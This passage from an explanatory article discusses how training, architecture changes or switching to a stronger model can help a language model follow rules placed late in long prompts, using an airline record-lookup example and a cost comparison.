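Training can permanently change how a model uses position, without extra steps when it runs. Hsieh and colleagues mention a dataset that He and others built in 2023 to teach models to focus on the most relevant documents in a long input, and note that this approach requires large amounts of data and training.

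A version for rules would put the same rule in many places in the prompt, surround it with other rules and conversations of varying length, and train the model on replies that follow it. The places should be spread evenly, because examples with the key text always in the middle could teach the model to favour the middle. Even then, some preference for early text may remain, as it did in the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained. Model makers can also change the architecture. Herasimchyk and colleagues mention altered versions of the softmax and positional encoding as effective examples.

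If the airline trained a model on its own record lookup, the model might learn only to look up records, wherever the rule appeared in the prompt and perhaps even without it. That would solve the immediate problem, but the airline would have to retrain the model when the procedure changed. To find out whether the model had learned to use late rules in general, the developer would have to test it on rules that weren't in the training data.

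Training needs either the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. According to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning.

### When to change the model instead of the prompt

Switching models is most likely to help when the rule is clear, nothing contradicts it, and the assistant follows it in a short prompt but not in a long one, because the developer has then ruled out the causes that rewriting could fix. There is some reason to expect an improvement, since newer models can handle far more keywords at once than those of 2025. Running the existing test set on another model is also less work than dividing 60 rules into separate sets.

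If the prompt itself is at fault, for example because two rules contradict each other, the developer should fix it before switching to a stronger model, which still couldn't follow both rules. Earlier results about position also become unreliable with a new model, because the effect of placing a rule early or late may differ.

If a stronger model costs 2 cents more per reply and raises compliance with the record lookup from 97% to 99%, the airline pays $1 for each additional lookup. If the program does the lookup itself, the airline doesn't need the stronger model for that rule, so the money is better spent on rules that need judgement.
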